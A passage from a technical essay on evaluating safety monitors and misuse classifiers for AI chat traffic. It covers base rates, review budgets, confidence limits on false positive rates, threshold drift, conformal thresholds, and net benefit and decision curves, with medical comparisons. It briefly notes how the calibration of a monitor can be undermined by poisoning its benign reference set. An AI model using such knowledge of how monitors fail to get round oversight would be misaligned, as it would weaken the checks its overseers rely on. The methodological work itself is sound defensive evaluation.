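This is a much better way to report results than precision on the balanced set, but its accuracy depends on the assumed base rate. The 8% is the estimated share of user requests in real chat logs that are malicious, and the researchers acknowledge that it was only the closest substitute they had for the rate at which models misbehave. If the true rate were 1%, the precision of the detector in their example would be 8%, and at 0.1% it would be 0.9%. The calculation takes seconds, so a paper can report precision at several base rates and let readers choose the one that fits their traffic.

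### A fixed number of reviews

Many operators start from the number of cases, K, that their team can read, rather than from a false positive rate. They want to give the team the K cases with the highest scores, which is called a top-K rule.

When positive cases are rare and traffic is steady, a fixed threshold and a top-K rule flag nearly the same conversations. A false positive rate of 1% on a million conversations means about 10,000 reviews. The rules differ when traffic changes. If the number of benign conversations doubles, a fixed threshold produces twice as many false alarms, and the team falls behind. A top-K rule keeps the workload the same by raising the threshold, so it may miss harmful conversations that the team would have read before the increase. If many people attack at once, a fixed threshold can catch more of them, whereas a top-K rule still flags only K conversations, so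 some attacks may push others out of the queue.

A fixed number of reviews makes it easier to compare detectors. Suppose that each catch brings a benefit b and each false alarm does harm h. If the detector finds TP positive cases among the K reviewed, the total value is

b × TP − h × (K − TP) = (b + h) × TP − h × K.

The last term is the same for every detector, so the detector that finds more positive cases is better whatever b and h are. The operator therefore doesn't have to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

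*Identical Runs, Different Results* compares two models that predict flight delays, where 10,000 of each month's million cases are positive. The model with the higher AUROC found fewer positives at the tightest review capacity, but this disadvantage disappears as capacity grows.

| Cases reviewed each month | Found by the model with AUROC 0.7695 | Found by the model with AUROC 0.7471 |
|---|---|---|
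| 5,000 | 562 | 603 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 |

A budget of 5,000 reviews corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.45%, and 20,000 reviews to about 1.9%. The ROC curves cross somewhere between these rates, so a comparison at the customary 1% could favor either model and wouldn't show which one suits a team with 5,000 reviews. The researchers call the table illustrative because they chose the two models and scored them on the same data.

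The reversal is much larger for the two monitors. With 1,500 reviews per million conversations, A finds 500 harmful conversations and B finds about 28. With 50,900 reviews, A finds about 525 and B finds 950. B is the better choice above roughly 27,500 reviews.

### How many negative cases a claim needs

Low false positive rates are hard to measure because the test set has to be large enough to contain some false alarms. Suppose a detector flags none of 3,000 benign cases. If its actual false positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore shows only that the rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In general, if a detector raises no false alarms in n benign cases, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

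| Result on benign cases | What it says about the true false positive rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 flagged in 300 | below about 1% |
| 0 flagged in 3,000 | below about 0.1% |
| 10 flagged in 10,000 | between about 0.05% and 0.18% |
| 0 flagged in 300,000 | below about 0.001% |

The third result is a measured false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For an operator with a million benign conversations, that range means about 500 to 1,800 false alarms.

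GPT-5.4's perfect precision on *PreAct-Bench* implies that it flagged no ethical plan. But even if the test included 1,000 ethical plans, the model's false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that false positive rate, precision would still be about 95% with a base rate of 8%, but only about 19% with a base rate of 0.1%.

These limits assume that the cases are independent, but benchmarks often contain many variants of the same prompt. 3,000 variants of 100 prompts give a less precise estimate of the false positive rate than 3,000 unrelated prompts. Having few positive cases also makes the true positive rate uncertain. A detector that catches 50 of 100 harmful requests has a true positive rate between about 40% and 60%, so a lead of a few percentage points over another detector means little on a set this small.

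### Thresholds that drift

Even with plenty of data, a threshold set on one kind of traffic can give a different false positive rate on another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of several safety monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection. When Karne instead set the thresholds to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts, the monitors flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

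Chance can't explain a gap of this size. A threshold that flags 100 of 10,000 sampled prompts has a true flag rate of roughly 0.8% to 1.2% on the same kind of traffic. The two collections differ in several ways, including language. In WildChat, 46% of the prompts were in English, compared with 79% in LMSYS.

For an operator, this would mean 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms per million benign prompts instead of the expected 10,000. It also complicates comparisons between papers. If one paper reports the true positive rate at 1% FPR on WildChat and another reports it on LMSYS-Chat, the second uses a stricter threshold, so its detector will look worse even if the two detectors are identical. A true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate means little unless the paper also describes the negative cases.

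### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on the false positive rate, provided that future benign cases resemble past ones. The operator collects n benign cases that played no part in building the detector and scores them. A new case with score s gets the value

p = (1 + number of the n benign cases that score s or higher) / (n + 1).

The operator flags the case if p is at most α, the highest acceptable false positive rate. With 2,000 benign cases and α = 1%, the operator flags a new case if no more than 19 of the 2,000 score at least as high. If the new case is benign and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 2,001 cases, so the chance that it lands in the top 20 is 20/2,001, just under 1%. Tied scores can only lower this chance. The value p measures how unusual the score would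 be for a benign case, not the probability that the case is benign.

With n benign cases, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so the detector can never flag anything at a false-alarm limit of 1% unless it has at least 99 benign cases. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999, and a limit of 0.001% requires at least 99,999.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) test the method on phishing and spam email detectors, with a limit of 1%. Two of the detectors are language models asked for a probability. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o gave only 10.

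| Detector | Ordinary threshold: FPR | Ordinary threshold: TPR | Conformal threshold: FPR | Conformal threshold: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The ordinary thresholds, which the researchers had tuned on a separate validation set, exceeded the false-alarm limit for both language models. The conformal thresholds stayed within it, but GPT-4o lost about a third of its correct detections. It produced so few distinct scores that the next lower threshold would have allowed too many false alarms, so the method had to use a far stricter one. Averaging GPT-4o's scores over three runs with some randomness gave 105 distinct values, and the true positive rate rose to 73.2% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

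Bista and colleagues stress that the method doesn't improve the ranking, and that someone who had the test set's labels could have picked the same thresholds by hand. The method also doesn't guarantee any true positive rate. They advise rejecting a detector if it misses too many positives at the required false positive rate.

The guarantee also holds only on average across sets of benign cases, so a single set can give a threshold whose false positive rate exceeds the limit. With 100 benign emails, BERT's false positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 percentage points, and the researchers recommend using at least that many.

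The more serious weakness is drift, since the guarantee assumes that new benign cases are like the old ones. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from one archive and tested it on those from another, its false positive rate was 2.1%, above the 1% limit. If an attacker rewords harmful requests, the detector may catch fewer of them, but the guarantee still holds because it covers only benign cases. An attacker who can slip suspicious-looking cases into the benign set can raise the threshold for everyone. The method is useful for setting thresholds, but the operator still has to check the traffic and repeat the procedure whenever the traffic or the detector changes.

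### Whether a fixed rate has a basis

Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUROC because a limit fixed in advance has no basis in decision theory. The same objection applies to a single fixed rate. Even a reasonable-sounding requirement, such as that a test find at least 90% of cancers, could require very different thresholds in different settings.

The monitor that rates conversations from 1 to 10 shows the difficulty. Lowering its threshold from 9 to 7 raises its true positive rate from 40% to 70% and its false positive rate from 1% to 5%. Whether this is a good exchange depends on the base rate:

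| Base rate | Extra catches per million | Extra false alarms per million | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | 36,000 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 39,600 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 300 | 39,960 | 133 |
| 0.01% | 30 | 39,996 | 1,333 |

An operator who caps the false positive rate at 1% rejects all four exchanges, while one who requires a detection rate of at least 70% accepts all four. Few people who considered the harms would do either. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold is right in the first two rows and wrong in the last two. Net benefit accounts for this by weighing the two errors directly.

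The best argument for measuring detection at a fixed review budget is that review capacity is often a hard limit. If a team can read 5,000 cases a month, it should compare classifiers by the number of positive cases among the 5,000 each ranks highest. Under the formula for top-K rules, this comparison doesn't depend on how harmful each error is. Van Calster and colleagues grant that resource constraints may play a role in setting thresholds. In security operations, Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring ranking quality among the top k alerts, with k matched to the number analysts can handle in a day.

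This reply is convincing for human review, but it doesn't cover automatic blocking, which has no queue and so no capacity limit. A 1% cap on wrongly blocked users is a judgement about harm, even if nobody states it as one. Capacity also doesn't show that every review is worth doing. If the team behind Monitor A went from 1,499 reviews to 50,900, it would find about 25 more harmful conversations, or one for about every 2,000 extra reviews. Whether that is worthwhile, and whether to hire more reviewers, again depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a review costs. If a paper doesn't specify who will run the detector, there is no known capacity to determine the rate, and any single choice is arbitrary. A curve over the whole plausible range, with enough negative cases to support its lower end, is more useful to that paper's readers than a single point.

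### Accuracy, F1 and Youden's index

Other papers combine the four outcomes at one threshold into a single number instead of choosing a rate. Accuracy is the share of cases the detector gets right. The F1 score equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). Youden's index is TPR − FPR.

Each of these has a built-in threshold. Suppose the operator knows the true probability p that a case is positive and wants to know whether flagging it would raise the score.

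- **Accuracy** rises if the case is more likely to be positive than negative, so the best threshold is always 0.5, because false alarms and misses count equally.
- **Youden's index** rises if p is greater than the base rate. When one case in 1,000 is positive, it treats 999 false alarms as no worse than one miss.
- **F1** rises if p is more than half the current F1 score. One more flag adds 2p to the expected number on top of the fraction and 1 to the number below, because 2TP + FP + FN is the number of flags plus the number of positive cases. The threshold therefore depends on how good the detector is, which has nothing to do with how harmful its errors are.

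In a simple example, 100 of 1,000 requests each have a 20% chance of being harmful, and the other 900 are certainly harmless. On average 20 requests are harmful. The operator can flag either the 100 doubtful requests or nothing:

| | Accuracy | F1 | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Flag the 100 doubtful requests | 92% | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Whether the operator should flag the 100 depends on what a flag does. Flagging them is right if it triggers a quick second check and the operator wants to act on any request with at least a 10% chance of being harmful, but wrong if it bans the user and the operator wants to be at least 50% sure. An operator choosing by accuracy would flag nothing in both cases, and one choosing by either of the other two measures would flag the 100 in both.

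This is why Van Calster and colleagues call such measures improper, meaning that a model with false probabilities can get a better expected score than one with the true probabilities. With the operator's threshold at 10%, a model that wrongly put the 100 requests at 5% would flag nothing and have higher accuracy than a model that correctly put them at 20%. With the threshold at 50%, a model that wrongly put them at 60% would have a higher F1 score and Youden's index than the correct model. Accuracy is free of this problem only when the operator's threshold is 50%, and Youden's index only when the threshold equals the base rate.

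The effect also appears with real data. Van Calster and colleagues corrected a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, because its probabilities were generally too low. Measures that reward true probabilities improved or stayed the same. But the corrected model flagged more women at the recommended threshold of 10%, which made almost all the summary measures of classification markedly worse. A team that chose between the two versions by accuracy or F1 would have kept the uncorrected one.

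At a base rate of 0.1%, accuracy is 99.85% for Monitor A and 95% for Monitor B, both lower than the 99.9% an operator would get by switching both monitors off. F1 ranks A higher (0.40 versus 0.04), while Youden's index ranks B higher (0.90 versus 0.50). The rankings differ entirely because the two measures treat different numbers of false alarms as equal to one miss, and the operator cannot choose that number in either measure.

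## Threshold probability and net benefit

With net benefit, the operator chooses how many false alarms count as much as one miss. The operator can derive this number from the harms involved or from the lowest probability at which a flag seems worthwhile, because each determines the other.

### When a flag is worth raising

Suppose that flagging a positive case brings a benefit b compared with leaving it alone, and that flagging a negative case does harm h compared with leaving it alone. If a case has a probability p of being positive, a flag brings an average benefit of p × b and does an average harm of (1 − p) × h. The operator should flag the case when

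p × b > (1 − p) × h.

The threshold probability t is the value of p at which the two sides are equal. Rearranging gives

t / (1 − t) = h / b, or t = h / (h + b).

The threshold t depends only on the ratio h/b, the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a catch. If one catch is worth 20 false alarms, h/b is 1/20 and t is 1/21, or 4.8%. If one catch is worth 500 false alarms, t is about 0.2%. Needing only the ratio helps because it is often hard to put actual values on the benefit and the harm, as Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) point out in *Decision curve analysis revisited*.

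The threshold probability depends on the action being considered rather than on the classifier. It may be far below 1% for a second check. An operator who wants to be 95% sure before banning a user is assuming that a wrong ban does 19 times as much harm as a correct ban does good.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It measures harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness, which it puts at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer detected and treated, 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour, and 0 for a benign tumour correctly rated low-risk. The benefit of detecting a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, the harm of a false alarm is 5, and the threshold t is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

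The benefit is 80 rather than 95 because treatment doesn't save everyone. The same correction matters for safety classifiers. If a monitor pauses an agent after the agent has deleted the files, catching the deletion is hardly better than missing it, so the benefit b is close to zero and a flag is worthwhile only at a high probability.

### From the threshold to net benefit

If a classifier makes TP catches and FP false alarms among N cases, the total value of its flags is b × TP − h × FP. Dividing by N gives the value per case, and dividing by b expresses it in catches:

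NB = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t).

The share of all cases that are true positives is π × TPR, and the share that are false positives is (1 − π) × FPR. Net benefit is therefore also

NB = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × t/(1 − t).

A net benefit of 0.0004 means that the classifier does as much good as one that catches 400 harmful conversations per million with no false alarms. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares the calculation to that of a wine importer who pays in euros and sells in dollars, and must convert one currency into the other to find the profit.

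Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0. Flagging everything has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), which is negative whenever the base rate π is below t. A perfect classifier reaches π, the highest possible value. A classifier is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than both flagging nothing and flagging everything.

The threshold t determines both which cases the operator flags and how much each false alarm counts. Using the same t for both purposes makes sense if the scores are calibrated probabilities, but can be harmful if they are not.

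Rousson and Zumbrunn trace net benefit to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 proposed judging predictions by the profit from true positives minus the loss from false positives. Van Calster and colleagues cite two sources for the link between harms and thresholds: a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on medical treatment and a 2001 paper by Elkan on machine learning. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin combined these ideas in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted a method that accounts for consequences but needs only the model's test data, so they derived the relative harms from the threshold probability. They also plotted net benefit over a range of thresholds.

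### Where the misses and true negatives went

The formula has no separate terms for false negatives and true negatives, but it accounts for both through b and h. The value b is the difference between a catch and a miss, and h is the difference between a false alarm and a true negative. The number of positive cases is also fixed, so every extra catch means one fewer miss. The formula therefore doesn't share the flaw that makes F1 and AUPRC unsuitable for blocking decisions.

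One can check this by adding up the harm of both kinds of error. The average per case is

(b × FN + h × FP) / N = b × (π − NB).

Since b and π are the same for every classifier evaluated on the same cases, the classifier with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost, which is the total harm from misses and false alarms.

Rousson and Zumbrunn instead take the benefit of correctly leaving people untreated and subtract the harm of wrongly doing so. The difference between two models is the same, but it can look larger or smaller on a chart because it is expressed in true negatives instead of true positives. They compared two models of death from heart disease that, at a threshold of 15%, seemed about equally good on the usual scale but visibly different on the true-negative scale.

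### ADNEX in 894 women

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women due to have surgery for an ovarian tumour, of whom 434 had cancer. The decision was between advanced and conservative surgery. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary advanced operations, so the exchange rate is 1/9.

| Who gets advanced surgery | Women with cancer | Women with a benign tumour | Net benefit |
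|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Women with an ADNEX risk of at least 10% | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Only women with cancer (perfect prediction) | 434 | 0 | 0.485 |

For ADNEX, net benefit is 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9 = 0.443, only 0.014 higher than for operating on everyone. Compared with operating on everyone, using the model spares 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. With false positives weighted at 1/9, avoiding those 296 operations counts as much as finding about 33 cancers, so the gain is equivalent to finding 13 more cancers among the 894 women.

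An AUROC of 0.91 does not show how small the gain is. Nearly half of these women had cancer, far more than the 10% at which advanced surgery becomes worthwhile, so giving it to everyone was already a good policy. In safety monitoring, by contrast, base rates are often far below t, so the baseline a classifier must improve on is flagging nothing.

The comparison also depends on the exchange rate between missed cancers and unnecessary operations. With the same 578 women flagged, ADNEX would do worse than giving everyone advanced surgery if a missed cancer were worse than about 15 unnecessary operations. But a doctor who held that view would also lower the threshold and flag more women. When Van Calster and colleagues changed the threshold and exchange rate together, ADNEX beat both simple policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range that doctors from several countries had considered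 reasonable.

### Monitors A and B

In a million conversations, Monitor A makes 500 catches and raises 999 false alarms, while Monitor B makes 950 catches and raises 49,950 false alarms. The table gives their net benefit in catches per million conversations.

| False alarms worth one catch | t | Monitor A | Monitor B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 450 | −1,548 | −48,950 |
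| 100 | 1.0% | 490 | 451 | −8,990 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 498 | 850 | −998 |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 500 | 948 | 950 |

If one catch is worth 20 false alarms, acting on B's flags is much worse than having no monitor, even though B's AUROC is 0.95. If one catch is worth 500 false alarms, B is clearly better than A. Reporting net benefit at only one of these rates would favor A at the first or B at the second, and wouldn't help a reader who doesn't know how many false alarms a catch is worth to them.

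However, an operator doesn't need to know the exact rate. B raises about 109 more false alarms than A for each extra catch, so B is better if a catch is worth more than that. An operator who is sure that a catch is worth between 200 and 2,000 false alarms can choose B.

The exchange rate can also set the threshold of a monitor whose scores are not probabilities. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that net benefit is highest at the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals

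(1 − π)/π × t/(1 − t).

At a base rate of 0.1%, with a catch worth 500 false alarms, the required slope is 999/500, or about 2. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile if each extra percentage point of false positive rate adds at least two points of true positive rate. For the monitor that rates conversations from 1 to 10, flagging scores of 9 or more gives a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 1%, a slope of 40. Lowering the threshold to 7 adds 30 points of true positive rate and 4 of false positive rate, a slope of 7.5. Lowering it further to 4 adds only 20 points of true positive rate and 15 of false positive rate, a slope of 1.3, so the operator should flag scores of 7 or more. If a catch is worth only 20 false alarms, the required slope is about 50. No threshold reaches that, so the operator should flag nothing.

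Developers can also train a model to maximize net benefit, rather than only using net benefit to evaluate it. Chi and Birbil (2026) do this with a simple points-based score in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, partly because a decision-maker can't determine from either AUROC or calibration which of two models to prefer at a given threshold. On eight public datasets and a large credit dataset, their score did about as well as standard methods or better.

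### Other ways to express the result

**Standardized net benefit** is net benefit divided by the base rate, so its maximum is always 1. ADNEX scores 0.912. Monitor A scores 0.45 when a catch is worth 20 false alarms, so it does as much good as a monitor that catches 45% of harmful conversations and never raises a false alarm. Standardizing makes results easier to compare across places with different base rates. Van Calster and colleagues report that some decision scientists object to it because the base rate is part of what makes a model useful. A score of 0.45 is equivalent to 450 catches per million conversations if one in a thousand is harmful, but fewer than five if one in 100,000 is.

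Standardized net benefit can also make a model look more useful than it is, because it measures improvement over treating nobody. *Using relative utility curves to evaluate risk prediction* (2009) uses relative utility, which measures a model's improvement over the better of treating everyone and treating nobody, as a fraction of the improvement perfect prediction would achieve. Perfect prediction would have a net benefit 0.057 higher than advanced surgery for everyone, and ADNEX's is 0.014 higher, so ADNEX's relative utility is only about 25%.

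**Expected cost** gives the same ranking as net benefit if both use the same flags. But Van Calster and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix the harms and then search for the threshold with the lowest expected cost, even if it differs from t. For ADNEX, with a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the best threshold was 6% rather than 10%, because the model's probabilities were too low for these women. By the formula above, this raises net benefit from 0.443 to about 0.446. The researchers chose the threshold and measured the cost on the same women, so the improvement may be smaller at another hospital.

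**The test tradeoff** is the number of cases one has to score for each extra catch, after deducting false alarms. It equals 1 divided by the gain in net benefit. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, doctors would have to use ADNEX on about 69 women to gain the equivalent of one more cancer found. That is easily worthwhile if the model needs only an ultrasound scan and a blood test, but perhaps not if it needs an invasive procedure. If a catch is worth 500 false alarms, replacing A with B gains one catch for every 2,840 conversations. If B takes much more computing power, the operator can decide whether one more catch justifies running it on 2,840 conversations.

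Vickers and colleagues also suggest subtracting the harm of the test from the net benefit. A doctor who would order at most 30 MRI scans to find one dangerous cancer, even if the scans were perfect, should subtract 1/30, or 0.033, for a model that needs such a scan. That is more than twice the net benefit ADNEX adds over treating everyone.

### Finding an exchange rate

The simplest way to set a threshold probability is to ask how many cases someone would act on to find one positive. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That means accepting up to nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, a threshold of 10%. The urologist then sets a range to cover colleagues and patients. The lower limit is 5%, because the urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a lower risk, partly because about 4% of biopsies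 cause an infection. The upper limit is 20%, because few patients would refuse a biopsy at a higher risk.

Such a range does not always settle whether a test is useful. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical blood marker that, among 100 men of whom 25 have cancer, would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies but miss 3 cancers. It is useful only to someone who thinks finding one cancer is worth fewer than about eight unnecessary biopsies. The urologist's range is 4 to 19, so doctors within it would disagree about whether to use the marker.

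For monitors, the head of a review team can answer the same question by saying how many flagged conversations the team should be willing to read to find one real attack. Another method, which *Targeted test evaluation* attributes to Pepe and colleagues, is to look at similar actions that people already consider justified. If a company's security staff think alerts are worth investigating when one in 50 is real, the threshold for a similar investigation of an AI agent should be no higher than 2%.

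Researchers can also measure preferences by experiment. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which patients and healthcare professionals chose between two CT scans for bowel cancer. One scan would find one more cancer among 5,000 people but send more healthy people for an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of false positives to find the most that each participant would accept.

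| False positives accepted for one more true positive (median) | Patients | Professionals | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4,250 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| Polyps | 22 | 6 | 6 |

For cancer, the highest number of false positives offered was 4,250, and a quarter of the participants still chose the extra detection at that number. The answers also depended on the presentation. Of 47 people who had at first accepted any number of false positives for cancer, 16 changed their minds when the researchers stressed the possible harms.

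Experts' guesses can be far off. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, recall a trial of software that helps radiologists find polyps. After talking with clinical colleagues, they had assumed that one more true positive was worth three false positives. They later concluded that the real number was far higher and that they had underestimated the software's benefit. The experiment by Boone and colleagues suggests a smaller error for polyps than for cancer, but even for polyps the patients' number was seven times the experts'.

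### Who should set it

Wynants and colleagues say that doctors' values tend to differ from patients' values, and that the patients' values ultimately matter more. Vickers and colleagues don't think patients need to help choose the range of thresholds for a research study, since a good range already covers their different preferences. This also seems reasonable for a benchmark of safety classifiers. But an operator has to pick one threshold, and cannot leave the choice to each user as a doctor can with each patient.

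In medicine, the same patient usually risks both a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation. In misuse monitoring, false alarms harm users, while the victims of a miss may never have used the model. If either group set the exchange rate, it would probably give too little weight to the error that harms the other. The developer isn't neutral either, because it loses revenue when it blocks customers, while most of the harm from a missed attack falls on others. This is a good reason for developers to publish the exchange rate they use, so that outsiders can dispute it.

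### The objection that safety has no price

Anyone who sets a threshold has implicitly judged how many blocked students are as bad as one successful cyberattack. This is the usual reply to people who may feel that such a comparison is wrong or impossible. At a base rate of 0.1%, lowering the threshold of the 1-to-10 monitor from 9 to 7 adds 133 false alarms for each extra catch. Lowering it further, from 7 to 4, would add about 749 for each. Stopping at 7 therefore makes sense only if a catch is worth between 133 and about 749 false alarms.

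A threshold chosen by a statistical rule can still be a poor fit for the harms of each kind of error. On an ADNEX dataset in which 41% of the women had cancer, Wynants and colleagues found that a threshold of 31% gave the fewest errors. Per 1,000 women, this threshold misses about 41 more cancers than the 6% threshold and avoids about 142 unnecessary operations, or 3.5 for each additional missed cancer. By the researchers' own estimate of the harms, the higher threshold would be worthwhile only if it avoided at least 16 unnecessary operations for each additional missed cancer.

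The reply is right that every threshold implies how many false alarms a catch is worth, but it doesn't show that the implied number is a good one. It also doesn't help much when people disagree by orders of magnitude about the harm of a miss, as they may with biological weapons. Someone who thinks a catch is worth 1,000 false alarms and someone who thinks it is worth a million both prefer Monitor B to Monitor A. But if a catch is worth more than about 19,000 false alarms, flagging everything is better than using B, so the second person should want to block all the traffic, as Anthropic nearly did with biology queries when it launched Fable 5.

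## Decision curves and scores for an uncertain threshold

An operator who doesn't know the threshold probability t exactly can plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of values of t, or average net benefit over the range and report one number. The Brier score and log loss are averages of this kind, although few operators would choose the range they cover.

### Drawing and reading a decision curve

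A decision curve has t on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. To draw one:

1. Decide what action a flag triggers, and work out the lowest and highest t that a reasonable person could hold for that action.
2. At each t in this range, flag the cases whose predicted probability is at least t, count the true and false positives, and calculate net benefit with the same t.
3. Add two reference lines. The line for flagging nothing stays at zero. The line for flagging everything starts at the base rate π when t is 0, and reaches zero when t equals π.
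4. Add the curves of any competing classifiers.

The option with the highest line at a given t is the best one for anybody with that threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a hypothetical study of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer. The plot stops at 20%, the highest threshold they consider reasonable for a biopsy. A prediction model has the highest line except below 2% or 3%, where a biopsy for everyone is slightly better. Thresholds that low are implausible, so the model is the best option at every plausible threshold. If two classifiers' curves cross at a plausible threshold, neither is best for everyone, and a report should give the thresholds at which each is better.

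Net benefit is above zero, the flag-nothing line, exactly when the precision of the flags is higher than t. It is above the flag-everything line exactly when the share of positive cases among the unflagged ones is lower than t. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains these comparisons to clinicians in terms of the observed risk in each group. A curve that drops below either line is a sign of miscalibration, unless the drop is due to chance, because the cases a calibrated classifier flags have a risk of at least t and the rest have a lower one.

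### The curves of Monitors A and B

If both monitors are calibrated, A's two scores are 33.4% and 0.05%, and B's are 1.9% and 0.005%. As t rises, an operator using either monitor goes from flagging everything to flagging only the high scores, and finally to flagging nothing. This gives the following net benefit, in catches per million conversations:

| t | Monitor A | Monitor B | Flag everything |
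|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| 0.01% | 900 | 945 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 499 | 900 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 495 | 699 | −4,020 |
| 1% | 490 | 445 | −9,091 |
| 5% | 447 | 0 | −51,579 |
| 20% | 250 | 0 | −248,750 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −998,000 |

B's curve is higher than A's until t reaches about 0.9%. It falls to zero at 1.9%, while A's stays positive up to 33%. Flagging everything is better than acting on B's high scores only when t is below about 0.005%. Acting on B's flags is very harmful when a catch is worth only 20 false alarms, but B's curve never becomes negative here because calibrated scores let an operator see that a 1.9% chance of harm is too low to act on at that exchange rate.

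On a linear axis from 0 to 100%, B's lead is hardly visible because it takes up less than 1% of the width. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, every factor of ten gets a fifth of the width, so B's lead takes up about 45% and A's about 31%. Medical decision curves rarely need a logarithmic axis, because few doctors would act on a risk of one in a thousand, but it should be the default for monitors that look for rare and serious misuse. The vertical axis also needs a limit just below zero, or the steep fall of the flag-everything line will compress the other curves.

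### Curves from a benchmark with too many positives

Net benefit depends on the base rate, so a curve drawn directly from a balanced benchmark applies only to traffic in which half the cases are positive. Medicine has the same problem when researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* reports net benefit at thresholds from 10% to 60%, but 33.8% of the people in the study had sepsis, compared with 5% to 15% in an emergency department. The researchers warn that the higher rate inflates the net benefit.

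If the benchmark's true and false positive rates carry over to real use, the correction is to put them into the formula for net benefit with the assumed base rate π. Rousson and Zumbrunn describe how to do this for medical studies that recruit cases and controls separately. Giving each case a weight has the same effect, and *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* recommends weighting for studies that sample controls from a larger group.

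For example, if a benchmark has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign conversations and the assumed base rate is 0.1%, each harmful conversation gets a weight of 0.1%/50%, or 0.002, and each benign one a weight of 99.9%/50%, or 1.998. Monitor A would catch 500 of the harmful conversations and wrongly flag one benign one. Dividing the weighted counts, 1 and 1.998, by 2,000 gives the 500 catches and 999 false alarms per million from the original example. The probabilities also need adjusting, since a high score from B means a 95% chance of harm on the benchmark but only 1.9% in this traffic.

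Because the base rate in real use is usually a guess, a paper should show curves for several. The choice matters a great deal for A and B:

| Assumed base rate | B is better than A if t is below | B's net benefit is zero above | A's net benefit is zero above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 16% | 28% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.19% | 4.8% |

An operator who would act on a 5% chance of harm should use monitor B if the base rate is 2% and monitor A if it is 0.1%. At 0.01%, neither monitor is worth acting on.

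### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Both are strictly proper, which means the true probabilities have a better expected score than any others.

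They are also averages over decisions. What they average is regret, R(t), the average harm per case when a false alarm does harm t and a miss does harm 1 − t. Unlike AUROC in Hand's result, they weight the thresholds in the same way for every model:

Brier score = 2 × ∫₀¹ R(t) dt

log loss = ∫₀¹ R(t) / (t(1 − t)) dt

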